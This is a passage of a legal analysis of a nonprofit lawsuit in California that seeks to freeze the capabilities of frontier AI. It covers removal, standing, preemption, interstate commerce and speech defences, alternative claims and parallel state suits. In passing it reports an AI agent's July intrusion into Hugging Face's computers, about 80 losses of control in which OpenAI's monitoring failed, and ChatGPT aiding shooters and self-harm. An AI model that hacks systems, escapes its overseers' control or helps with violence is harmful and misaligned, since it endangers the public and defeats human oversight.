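| Money sought | Billions of dollars | None |
| Immediate effect of the order | Most local industry would close | Existing AI products would stay available |
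| Government limits on the activity | Limits on various pollutants | No limit on how capable a model may be |
| Government permission | Revocable permits for equipment other than vehicles | None required by SB 53 |

The first four differences help the nonprofits. Their case would be far easier to manage. A cap at the November 12 level wouldn't require the judge to invent a new standard, as a limit on smog would, though the judge would still have to define capability.

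The difference in regulation helps both sides. When the judges rejected Diamond's suit, agencies were already setting limits, whereas rejecting the nonprofits' suit would leave the capability of AI models with no limit. But a judge in the AI case would have much less to start from than a judge in 1971, who could have used the agencies' research and existing standards. The companies would add that if judges stayed out of a field where lawmakers had already decided to impose limits, they should be even more reluctant to enter one where lawmakers haven't.

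*Diamond* also leaves room for a narrower case. The judges assumed that a person whom a particular polluter had unreasonably harmed could sue for damages and an injunction. They also recognized that asking for too much doesn't defeat a complaint on a general demurrer if the facts justify some relief. They examined the relief Diamond sought more closely because he was suing on behalf of a class. The nonprofits aren't, so if their allegations about the intrusions are sufficient, they may get past a demurrer even if the judge would never order the freeze.

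### Has the legislature told judges to decide?

CashCall also asked for abstention. A federal judge had agreed that no court could find its rates unconscionable without deciding which rates were too high, and that this was the legislature's job. In *De La Torre*, the California Supreme Court called the argument "beguiling" and rejected it. The court had stayed out of a dispute in 1991, when tenants challenged landlords' requirement that applicants earn three times the rent, because there was no "clear legislative direction" to regulate such policies. But lawmakers had made unconscionable loans illegal, so the court said abstaining would be "impermissible shirking."

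Public Citizen, now one of the AI plaintiffs, joined a brief supporting CashCall's borrowers and can make much the same argument again. Unconscionability is a flexible doctrine with a long history in the courts, and the justices thought that history gave judges expertise of their own. The legislature also chose a flexible definition when it outlawed public nuisances in 1872, and judges have applied it ever since to dangers that no specific rule covers.

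The companies can answer that the legislature expressly applied unconscionability to consumer loans when it lifted the caps on them, whereas nobody in 1872 was considering whether to limit machine intelligence. They can't make that argument against the hacking claims, because the legislature passed section 502 to prevent unauthorized access to computers.

The justices' comments on remedies are worse for the nonprofits. They defended a finding of unconscionability partly because it depends on the circumstances of a particular loan, whereas an interest-rate cap applies to every loan above it. They suggested that judges could order changes to CashCall's advertising or require a waiting period before it paid out a loan, but they took no position on remedies that would work like a general cap. They cited a 1994 case in which a trial judge had ordered a bank to cut its check-processing fee from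 $3 to $1.73 and an appeals court had called the injunction inappropriate.

The freeze is a cap because it would forbid a more capable model, however carefully the company had tested it. An order to keep hacking tests off the internet would be much closer to the remedies the justices suggested. *De La Torre* therefore gives a judge good reason to hear the nonprofits' case but little reason to grant the freeze.

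### Washington's accord and Amodei's proposal

The companies will also argue that elected officials are already working on the problem. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All five developer groups in the lawsuit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), signed it, as did the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

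The accord can't create a safe harbor under the UCL, because the California legislature had no part in it. Whether federal law could block the claim is a separate question. The accord is also a poor substitute for a court order, because it is voluntary and, as EconoTimes notes, has no sanction for a company that ignores it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The nursing home judges deferred to a department with the power and the duty to enforce the law, but the accord gives no one that role.

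A separate federal process for reviewing frontier models has similar problems. On September 9, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the voluntary framework behind his June executive order. A judge can hardly find that a regulator offers a better remedy if the rules are secret. That could change, since the White House is considering making the September accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

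Dario Amodei's proposal is far more demanding. His November 2026 essay announcing Anthropic's training delay also outlined a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

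The nonprofits can quote this as a defendant's own admission that companies shouldn't have the last word on what they train. It would also be awkward for Anthropic to claim that no outsider could sensibly judge whether a training run is too dangerous. But Anthropic can instead say that Amodei wants a new law because existing laws don't give anybody this power, and that his proposal depends on inspectors and technical tests that a trial court doesn't have. Even the length of the waiting period is a choice between 60 and 90 days, and a judge reading *Diamond* would probably think that lawmakers should make it.

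## Could federal law move the case or block it?

Current federal law probably won't block the case, and the companies will have trouble moving it to federal court. Congress could pass a statute that overrides state law on AI development, which could end the claim for a freeze. The constitutional defenses, which rest on interstate commerce and free speech, are more likely to narrow an order than to end the suit.

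### Getting into federal court

A defendant can move, or "remove", a state case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. The defendant must do so within 30 days after the plaintiffs formally deliver the complaint, and the other defendants who have received it usually have to agree. Bot Mutiny reported no notice of removal on November 13, and later press accounts mention none either. Even a company that received the complaint on the day of filing would have until December 14, because the thirtieth day is a Saturday and the deadline moves to Monday.

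Federal courts can hear a case that arises under federal law, but a judge decides whether it does by looking at the plaintiff's claim and ignoring the defenses. In *Caterpillar v. Williams* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant can't move a case from state to federal court by arguing that federal law overrides state law (preemption), even if both sides agree that preemption is the only real issue. So the companies' federal defenses, however good, generally won't get them into federal court.

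Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs sue only under state law, but their case could still raise a federal issue if they cite the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a predicate law that the July attack violated. Under *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), a state claim can belong in federal court if it necessarily raises a disputed and substantial federal issue. In *Rains v. Criterion Systems* (1996), a fired employee relied on both federal and California discrimination law. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to state court because California law could support the claim by itself, so the claim did not necessarily raise a federal issue. The nonprofits can likewise argue that section 502, California's hacking law, covers the same intrusions.

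Anthropic has already failed once to keep an unfair competition case in federal court. Reddit sued it in San Francisco Superior Court in June 2025 for taking users' posts to train Claude, and unfair competition was one of its claims. Anthropic removed the case within days, arguing that Reddit was actually alleging copyright infringement, which only federal courts can hear. According to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026), a federal judge disagreed and returned the case to state court on March 30, 2026. The nonprofits' suit doesn't involve copying, so Anthropic would have an even weaker argument this time. But Anthropic's removal delayed Reddit's case by almost ten months, so even a failed removal can help a defendant.

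### The home-state rule

Federal courts also have "diversity jurisdiction" over state-law cases in which more than $75,000 is at stake and no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant. The nonprofits aren't asking for money, but the Ninth Circuit lets a judge count what an injunction would cost the defendant toward the $75,000, and a freeze would cost far more than that.

A federal statute forbids removal based on diversity jurisdiction if any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Diversity jurisdiction is meant to protect outsiders from local bias, and OpenAI is being sued in its own city. Anthropic, Google and Meta are also Californian. SpaceX, the only Texan defendant, can't use diversity to remove the case while the other four are defendants. The plastics case against ExxonMobil, also a Texas company, stayed in federal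 court, but it had no Californian co-defendants.

Some defendants try to avoid the home-state rule by removing a case before the plaintiff has served anyone. Federal appeals courts elsewhere have allowed this "snap removal", but the Ninth Circuit declined to decide the question in *Casola v. Dexcom* (2024). The nonprofits would also have to object within 30 days of a removal, or they could lose the rule's protection under Ninth Circuit precedent.

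A separate statute lets a company move a case to federal court if the case is about something the company did under a federal officer's direction, and the home-state rule doesn't apply. AI developers that work for the government might try this. But the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007) that close federal regulation of a company isn't enough, and there is no sign that any official directed the test that led to the July attack. Even a failed attempt could delay the case, because the companies could appeal an order sending it back to state court, which the law usually doesn't allow.

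### The companies would have to defend the nonprofits' standing

If the companies got the case into federal court, they would be in the odd position of having to argue that the people suing them have a real injury. Whoever wants a federal court to hear a case must show that the plaintiff has standing under the U.S. Constitution, which requires a real injury.

That has been harder since *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged federal decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The associations said they had paid for studies, petitions and public education in response. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against what a defendant does. *Havens*, the older housing case that advocacy groups rely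 on, involved false information that directly disrupted a group's counseling service for people looking for homes.

California law counts diverted staff time as a loss, but much of what press accounts describe here looks like the spending that failed to establish federal standing in the mifepristone case. Heat Initiative might do better if AI incidents have disrupted a service it runs for families. Irreplaceable would probably fail because it mainly organizes and lobbies.

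In federal court, Public Citizen could also argue that AI development endangers its members, because the Constitution, unlike the UCL, lets a group rely on its members' injuries. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted a similar argument about a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The challenged rule gave each person only about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer, but NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the court expected two to four of them to get the disease as a result.

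Public Citizen itself tried this soon afterwards and lost. It argued that a weak federal standard for tire-pressure monitors would cause more car accidents and injure some of its members. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's mifepristone decision, required proof of both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial resulting chance of harm. The court found in 2008 that the group hadn't provided it. The AI companies would be reluctant to supply that proof on Public Citizen's behalf, because they would have to tell one judge that their products are seriously dangerous and another that the danger is speculative.

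If nobody can show federal standing, the case goes back to state court in San Francisco. The removal statute requires a federal court to return a removed case if it lacks jurisdiction, and the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016) that this normally means remand, not dismissal. The mifepristone decision therefore doesn't let the companies end the suit, and mostly gives them a reason not to move it to federal court.

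### What would change if the case stayed

A federal judge would ask whether the claim is "plausible on its face", a somewhat tougher test than a California judge applies on a demurrer. The nonprofits would need to allege enough facts to make catastrophe a reasonable inference, not just a possibility. The judge would also have to follow the Ninth Circuit's interpretation of the federal hacking law in its decision on Perplexity's shopping agent.

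*Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020) limits equitable remedies in federal court. These are the orders and repayments that judges grant when damages aren't enough. Under *Sonner*, a plaintiff who wants restitution for past harm must show that damages would be inadequate, even if California law doesn't require this. Kathleen Sonner had sued over a drink sold as a treatment for joint pain. Shortly before trial, she dropped her claim for damages and asked for $32 million in restitution under the UCL and a related statute, so that a judge would decide the case instead of a jury. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her because damages would have given her the same money for the same harm.

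*Sonner* is a poor fit for the nonprofits' request because they want to prevent future harm, and no payment to Public Citizen would stop an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers next year. The companies could still argue that an injured business such as Hugging Face can sue for its own losses, but such a suit wouldn't protect future victims. Even if *Sonner* applied, the Ninth Circuit held in *Guzman v. Polaris* (2022) that a plaintiff who loses on this ground may bring the claim again in state court.

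### Has Congress overridden state AI law?

As of early December 2026, federal law apparently could not move the case or block it. Preemption is the most powerful federal defense because it can end a claim in any court, but the companies need a federal law that preempts the claim.

Congress has come close to passing a law preempting state AI laws several times. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), House Republicans considered attaching a similar measure to the annual defense bill. That effort also failed. Two drafts from 2026 matter more for this lawsuit.

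Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

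The companies would say that a court order against building more capable models directly targets AI development. The nonprofits would answer that the UCL dates from the 1930s and applies to every business, so it doesn't target AI. They could cite *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state boat-safety "laws or regulations" still allowed an injury suit for damages under judge-made law. But an injunction that specifies which models a company may build is much more like a regulation than an award of damages is, so the companies would probably win this argument against the freeze. The hacking claims would probably survive, because a law against breaking into computers isn't about model development.

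Negotiators on the other draft, in the Senate, wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That would probably end the nonprofits' lawsuit but let a federal agency do some of what they want. In late September, News From The States judged Congress unlikely to act on the larger dangers of AI before the midterm elections (*'Dumbfounds us all'*, 2026).

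A new federal statute could affect this case even if Congress passed it years from now. The nonprofits want an injunction governing future conduct, and courts generally apply the law in force when they issue or continue one. The companies could therefore lose at trial in 2029 and still escape the injunction if Congress passed a law blocking it in 2030.

### Why an executive order isn't enough

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set out a strategy for preempting state AI laws and used federal funding to pressure states, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). A legislative framework followed in March 2026, but Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that it urged Congress to act and didn't itself change the law.

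The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties are supreme over state law, and a president can't add to that list by signing an order. According to JD Supra's *What to Expect in AI Regulation in 2026*, only Congress and the courts can overturn state laws, so Trump's order can't. The best precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican citizens on death row. Texas refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president couldn't force it to comply without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The White House Accord, which CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes as voluntary, has even less legal force.

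The companies' best argument that doesn't rely on a federal statute is that the case interferes with foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The law interfered with agreements the president had reached with Germany and other countries over how to settle claims on those policies. The companies could argue that a San Francisco judge who halts American AI while Chinese developers continue would also interfere with national policy. The concern is reasonable, but *Garamendi* depended on formal agreements with foreign governments, and the companies have none to cite. If the United States signed an agreement with China about the pace of AI development, this defense would be much stronger.

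### How federal law defeated a UCL claim against OpenAI

*Tremblay v. OpenAI* is an example of Congress overriding state law. Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman, Michael Chabon and other authors accused OpenAI of training its models on their books without permission, which they claimed was both copyright infringement and an unfair business practice under the UCL.

In February 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed several of the plaintiffs' other claims against OpenAI but let the UCL unfairness claim proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) notes that she warned in a footnote that the Copyright Act might preempt it. OpenAI then argued that it did, and on July 30 she dismissed the claim without permission to amend because she found it "qualitatively the same" as the infringement claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Unfair Competition Claim in Sarah Silverman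 Case* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a group of YouTube creators didn't oppose the same argument when OpenAI made it against them.

The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright. A state claim can survive if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Reddit's claims against Anthropic passed that test because they involved broken user agreements and bypassed technical barriers. The authors' UCL claim was about the copying itself.

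The AI nonprofits aren't claiming anything equivalent to copyright, so *Tremblay* doesn't directly threaten their case. It does show that preemption can eliminate a state-law claim entirely when a federal statute applies. The *Tremblay* plaintiffs could continue with their copyright claim, but the nonprofits would have no other claim to pursue if theirs were preempted.

### Can California set a limit for the whole country?

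The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The companies will argue that a single state judge shouldn't decide how capable the AI models Texans use can be.

The U.S. Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban effectively regulated farmers in states like Iowa. The producers argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch explained that the main concern is with states that favor their own businesses over outsiders, and the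 pork law treated both alike.

The freeze doesn't favor local companies either. Four of the five developers it would restrain are Californian, while competitors in other states could carry on.

Under the remaining test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices disagreed in *Ross* about how to apply this test. Three thought judges had no way to weigh higher pork prices against the moral value of treating pigs better, while four others thought the producers had alleged enough of a burden for their lawsuit to continue. A freeze would impose a much larger burden than the pork law, but its benefit would also be much larger if the nonprofits could prove the danger.

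The companies' best reply to *Ross* is that the pork law applied to pork sold in California. A farmer could still use small pens for pork bound for Ohio, but a company banned from developing a more capable model couldn't sell that model in Ohio either. SpaceX has the strongest version of this argument because its headquarters and largest data center are outside California. Gorsuch distinguished the pork law from an older Illinois statute that directly regulated transactions with no connection to Illinois. If SpaceX sells AI services to Californians, it has some connection to California, but a judge might still hesitate to forbid a training run in Tennessee.

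This defense would therefore probably narrow an order. A judge worried about interstate commerce could limit the freeze to work done in California, or to offering more capable models to people there. The second version would closely resemble the pork law and be the safest constitutionally. But it would do very little to reduce the risk of extinction, because a dangerous model in Nevada could harm Californians without anyone selling it to them.

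### Is building an AI model speech?

The companies could also argue that a language model produces speech and that an order against better models would suppress that speech in advance. Courts are especially suspicious of such orders, which they call prior restraints. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state law violated the freedom of the press by letting judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances.

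A 1986 nuisance case favors the nonprofits. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books*, officials in New York State wanted to close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem, even though the closure would stop the store from selling books, because the state was targeting the prostitution, not the books. The nonprofits can similarly argue that they object to what AI systems do, not to any opinions in their output.

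Courts haven't settled how much protection AI output has. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company claimed First Amendment protection. In May 2025, the federal judge said she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. A few months later, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in Sacramento struck down a California law against deceptive election content, including AI-generated videos, on free speech grounds. The two decisions are compatible because Christopher Kohls was a person using AI to make political parodies.

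Courts have also given software only partial protection as speech. A federal appeals court held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code can be speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what the code does when it runs. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), about California's limits on addictive social media feeds, the Ninth Circuit said that whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on the facts. A feed that only responds to what users click may express nothing. Training a model on a company's own computers seems further from speech than publishing the model's code or a paper about it, and an AI agent that breaks into a server isn't expressing an opinion.

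The freeze is still vulnerable because it is so broad. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests outside a Florida abortion clinic, the Supreme Court held that an injunction may "burden no more speech than necessary" to serve an important public interest, even if it isn't aimed at any message. The nonprofits' proposed limit would cover a model that had improved only at writing history essays. If a judge decided that AI output deserves protection, a cap on all abilities would be harder to defend than a cap on hacking or bioweapons abilities. The nonprofits would have to prove that those abilities can't be separated from general capability, which is both a technical and a legal question.

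In California, a defendant who says a suit targets its speech can also file an early motion to strike it, which usually stops the exchange of evidence until the judge rules. The law exempts some suits brought purely in the public interest, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied that exemption in the plastics case, even though the state attorney general was pursuing a similar suit. The AI nonprofits also seek nothing for themselves that the public wouldn't get, so they have a good chance of qualifying. If the court agrees that they qualify, the companies can't appeal that ruling immediately, and the motion would delay the case by weeks or months instead of years.

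## Why did the plaintiffs choose this law?

The nonprofits have explained why they want the companies stopped, but press accounts don't report why they chose the UCL. They may have chosen it because it lets a group that has lost only some staff time ask a judge to forbid future conduct, whereas most of the alternatives are meant for people who have already been hurt or for public officials.

### What the plaintiffs and their lawyers have said

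Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs write that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. According to Reuters, they also argue that no industry has the right to "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products." The Associated Press reports that Congress has stopped short of regulating AI and that the president has encouraged the companies to police themselves. Together, these are reasons to go to court, but not to choose the UCL over another law.

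Public Citizen says on its website that litigation can influence policy and "meaningfully slow abuses of power." In March 2026, one of the lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, gave a talk at Harvard about using impact litigation, meaning lawsuits intended to change more than the plaintiffs' own situation, as a tool for AI safety (Berkman Klein Center, *Impact Litigation for Safe AI*, 2026). He had already co-written open letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that helped win concessions when OpenAI restructured. So at least one of the lawyers had considered using the courts to influence AI companies well before the July attack.

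These statements explain the decision to sue. The reasons for choosing the UCL are a matter of inference.

### The other routes

| Route | Who can sue | What harm the plaintiff must prove | Main remedies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | Public officials, or a private party that lost money or property | For a private party, a small economic loss caused by the practice | Injunction and restitution; penalties for officials only | Judge |
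| Negligence | The injured person | An actual injury, usually to a person or to property | Damages | Usually a jury |
| Public nuisance, sued on directly | Public officials, or a private party with a special injury | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public | Injunction; damages for a private party | Judge for the injunction, usually a jury for damages |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity | The injured person | An actual injury of the kind that makes the activity dangerous | Damages | Judge on whether the activity qualifies, usually a jury on the rest |
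| SB 53 | The state attorney general | None, but the developer must have broken the act | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | A court |
| Federal hacking law (CFAA) | Usually a victim with at least $5,000 in losses within a year | Loss from an intrusion | Damages and injunction | Jury for damages, judge for the injunction |

A negligence claim would probably be dismissed because the nonprofits' loss, diverted staff time, is purely economic. In 2015 a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses couldn't sue for negligence over lost income alone, without any injury to people or property. The nonprofits' loss may still be enough to let them sue under the UCL.

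Strict liability also requires an injury. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), an exterminator released cyanide gas under a restaurant to kill cockroaches, and the gas made a man in the drugstore next door ill. The California Supreme Court held the exterminator liable without proof of carelessness. It also held that the judge decides whether an activity is dangerous enough for this rule. The nonprofits could argue that training a frontier model is dangerous enough, but they can't point to anyone it has injured.

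Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco in October for people allegedly harmed by OpenAI's products, after a dozen earlier ones. According to Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*, the group uses older doctrines such as product liability and consumer protection. These fit the case of a family whose child has died, but they offer little to a plaintiff who wants to prevent something that hasn't happened.

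It's less obvious why the nonprofits left out a direct nuisance claim, which would allow an injunction. The most likely reason is the special-injury rule. If they had pleaded nuisance separately and lost on that rule, the companies would have argued that the UCL claim was the same claim under another name. But the environmental groups suing ExxonMobil pleaded both, and still had a case after the judge dismissed their UCL claim. The AI plaintiffs can still add a nuisance claim, since California lets a plaintiff amend a complaint once without the court's permission before its opposition to a demurrer is due.

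A suit under SB 53 would require help from the attorney general, and the law's duties are mostly about disclosure. The federal hacking law is a better fit for Hugging Face than for Public Citizen. Congress might create a broader law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse, but that push has not produced a law that anyone can sue under. A federal suit would also have required the nonprofits to meet the stricter federal test for standing.

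### Paying for a catastrophe in advance

Lawyers had been thinking about this problem for years before the suit. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law, the common-law rules on compensation for injuries, will largely govern frontier AI for now because so little regulation applies before harm occurs. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) ask what role tort law should play before and after lawmakers regulate AI.

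Tort law can make companies more careful even before anyone sues them, because they know they may have to pay for an accident. This deterrent works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages, and for smaller catastrophes that cost more than the company and its insurers have. Anthropic has told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

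Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way around this. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil suggests changing tort law so that people can sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". Under the proposal in Weil's essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a company would pay punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, for a smaller accident that points to a risk nobody could insure. For example, if a certain kind of failure caused a $10 million accident 1,000 times for every $1 trillion catastrophe, the company would owe an extra $1 billion for each accident, so that it had paid for the catastrophe before it happened.

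The July attack on Hugging Face is roughly the sort of accident Weil had in mind, although someone would have to estimate the ratio without good data. But Weil writes that existing law on punitive damages is poorly suited to these risks, so a plaintiff in 2026 would first have to persuade a court or legislature to change it.

The UCL already allows an injunction against conduct that a business merely "proposes to engage" in, so it offers the right remedy for a nonprofit trying to stop future development. That doesn't make the claim a good one. Law360 summed up the lawyers' view as "Not So Fast" in the headline of its September article on such suits.

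### One judge, no jury

UCL cases are also tried without a jury. The leading decision is *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020). Nationwide Biweekly sold a service that made homeowners' mortgage payments every two weeks. California district attorneys accused it of misleading people about the savings and sought an injunction, restitution and civil penalties. The company demanded a jury, arguing that a civil penalty is a kind of punishment that juries have traditionally decided.

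California's constitution protects the right to a jury as it existed in 1850, when the state entered the Union. At that time juries heard "legal" claims, typically for money damages, and judges alone heard "equitable" ones, such as requests for injunctions. The California Supreme Court held that a UCL case is mainly equitable, even if the government also seeks penalties, so a judge decides it without a jury. The legislature had deliberately used broad terms such as "unfair", and the justices thought it expected judges to apply them with the flexibility of the old equity courts. A judge also gives reasons, which other businesses can read and a higher court can review.

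The nonprofits aren't asking for money, so their case is even more clearly equitable. But they probably didn't choose the UCL to avoid a jury. A judge decides whether to grant an injunction under any of these laws, and jurors might well have been sympathetic. Public Citizen published an article headlined "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately". If that is even partly true, a San Francisco jury could be more receptive to the plaintiffs than a judge who worries about being reversed on appeal.

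The main advantage for the plaintiffs is probably simplicity. If they had also asked for damages, a jury might have had to decide the facts common to both claims, and the plaintiffs would have had to prove what each injury was worth.

### Who pays for the case?

The UCL itself doesn't provide for a winning plaintiff to recover attorney's fees. But section 1021.5 of the California Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge order the losing side to pay them if the case enforced an important right affecting the public interest and brought a significant benefit to the public or a large class of people. The cost of the case must also be large enough, compared with what the plaintiff stood to gain financially, to justify the award. The nonprofits would easily meet this last condition because they stand to gain no money.

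The plaintiffs might recover attorney's fees even without a judgment. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), DaimlerChrysler had advertised that a pickup truck could tow about 6,400 pounds when it could tow only about 2,000. After buyers sued, the company offered to take the trucks back, and the judge dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. The California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can still get fees if their lawsuit had some merit, it caused the defendant to change its behavior, and they made a reasonable attempt to settle before filing.

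If one of the five developers adopted much stricter testing because of this suit, the nonprofits could ask it to pay their lawyers. They would have to prove that the suit caused the change, which might be difficult when Florida, California and the Federal Trade Commission are also pressing the same companies. If the nonprofits lose, they probably won't have to pay the companies' lawyers, because section 1021.5 is meant to encourage suits in the public interest.

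### What they could gain without a freeze

The nonprofits may value the companies' internal records almost as much as an injunction. California lets plaintiffs request documents as early as ten days after they deliver the complaint, although a judge in a case this large may well pause those requests until after ruling on a demurrer. If the case survives, the nonprofits could ask how many tests OpenAI ran for its 80 or so losses of control, what its engineers wrote when their monitoring failed, and whether Google and Meta have had unreported incidents. They could also question executives under oath about the probabilities they have given in interviews.

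There is a good San Francisco precedent for this. In 1991 a lawyer named Janet Mangini sued the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds under the UCL, claiming that its Joe Camel cartoon advertisements encouraged minors to smoke. The California Supreme Court let the case go forward in 1994. The company settled before trial in 1997 and, as part of the settlement, released internal documents about marketing to young people; those documents are still public. Mangini didn't have to show that she had lost anything, because Proposition 64 had not yet passed. The court later rejected its 1994 reasoning on federal preemption, so the same suit would fail today.

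AI companies would ask the judge for a protective order, which could prevent the nonprofits from publishing trade secrets or details that would help hackers. Such an order would be sensible, but documents that lawyers file as evidence for a motion or use at trial are public unless the company gives the judge a strong reason to seal them, so some of the material would probably become public.

Whitmer cares about disclosure. In a case over California's law on AI training data, 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public’s Right to Know* quotes Whitmer calling transparency about how companies develop and deploy models "critical to public safety". That case had a different aim, so the quote is only weak evidence of what the lawyers want here.

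### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida's case suggests that a lawsuit can have an effect before a court rules. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT, which had given information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. Press accounts don't name the statute, but the obvious candidate is the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, Florida's main law against misleading business practices. It lets the attorney general seek an injunction.

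OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida asked the judge in September to bar new ones developed without outside oversight, but it's hard to know how much the request influenced that decision. The company had other reasons to pause, including the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so either it had already trained that model, it had resumed training, or the pause didn't cover that model.

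After Florida's request, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that AI policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company," according to Reuters. The nonprofits partly address that objection by suing five developers, which may be one reason they included Google, Meta and SpaceX despite having little evidence of incidents involving them.

On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages. The suits again mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, in particular of reassuring parents about products that were dangerous for children. Claims like these normally rest on each state's consumer protection act. Some of the suits add other claims, such as Montana's claim under state privacy law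 over children's data and Iowa's separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The eight states want financial penalties, which the nonprofits can't get. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. This is close to the nonprofits' second requested order, but its condition would let the work resume. The condition is vague, since people disagree about human values and there is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with them. Still, a judge may find it easier to grant a ban that a company can end by meeting a condition than one without such a condition.

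The facts behind the states' main claim are also easier to prove, because the states can compare what OpenAI told parents with what ChatGPT did. But a limit on AI research isn't a natural remedy for deception, so if the states win, they will face much the same remedy problem as the nonprofits.

### Sued for racing, sued for slowing down

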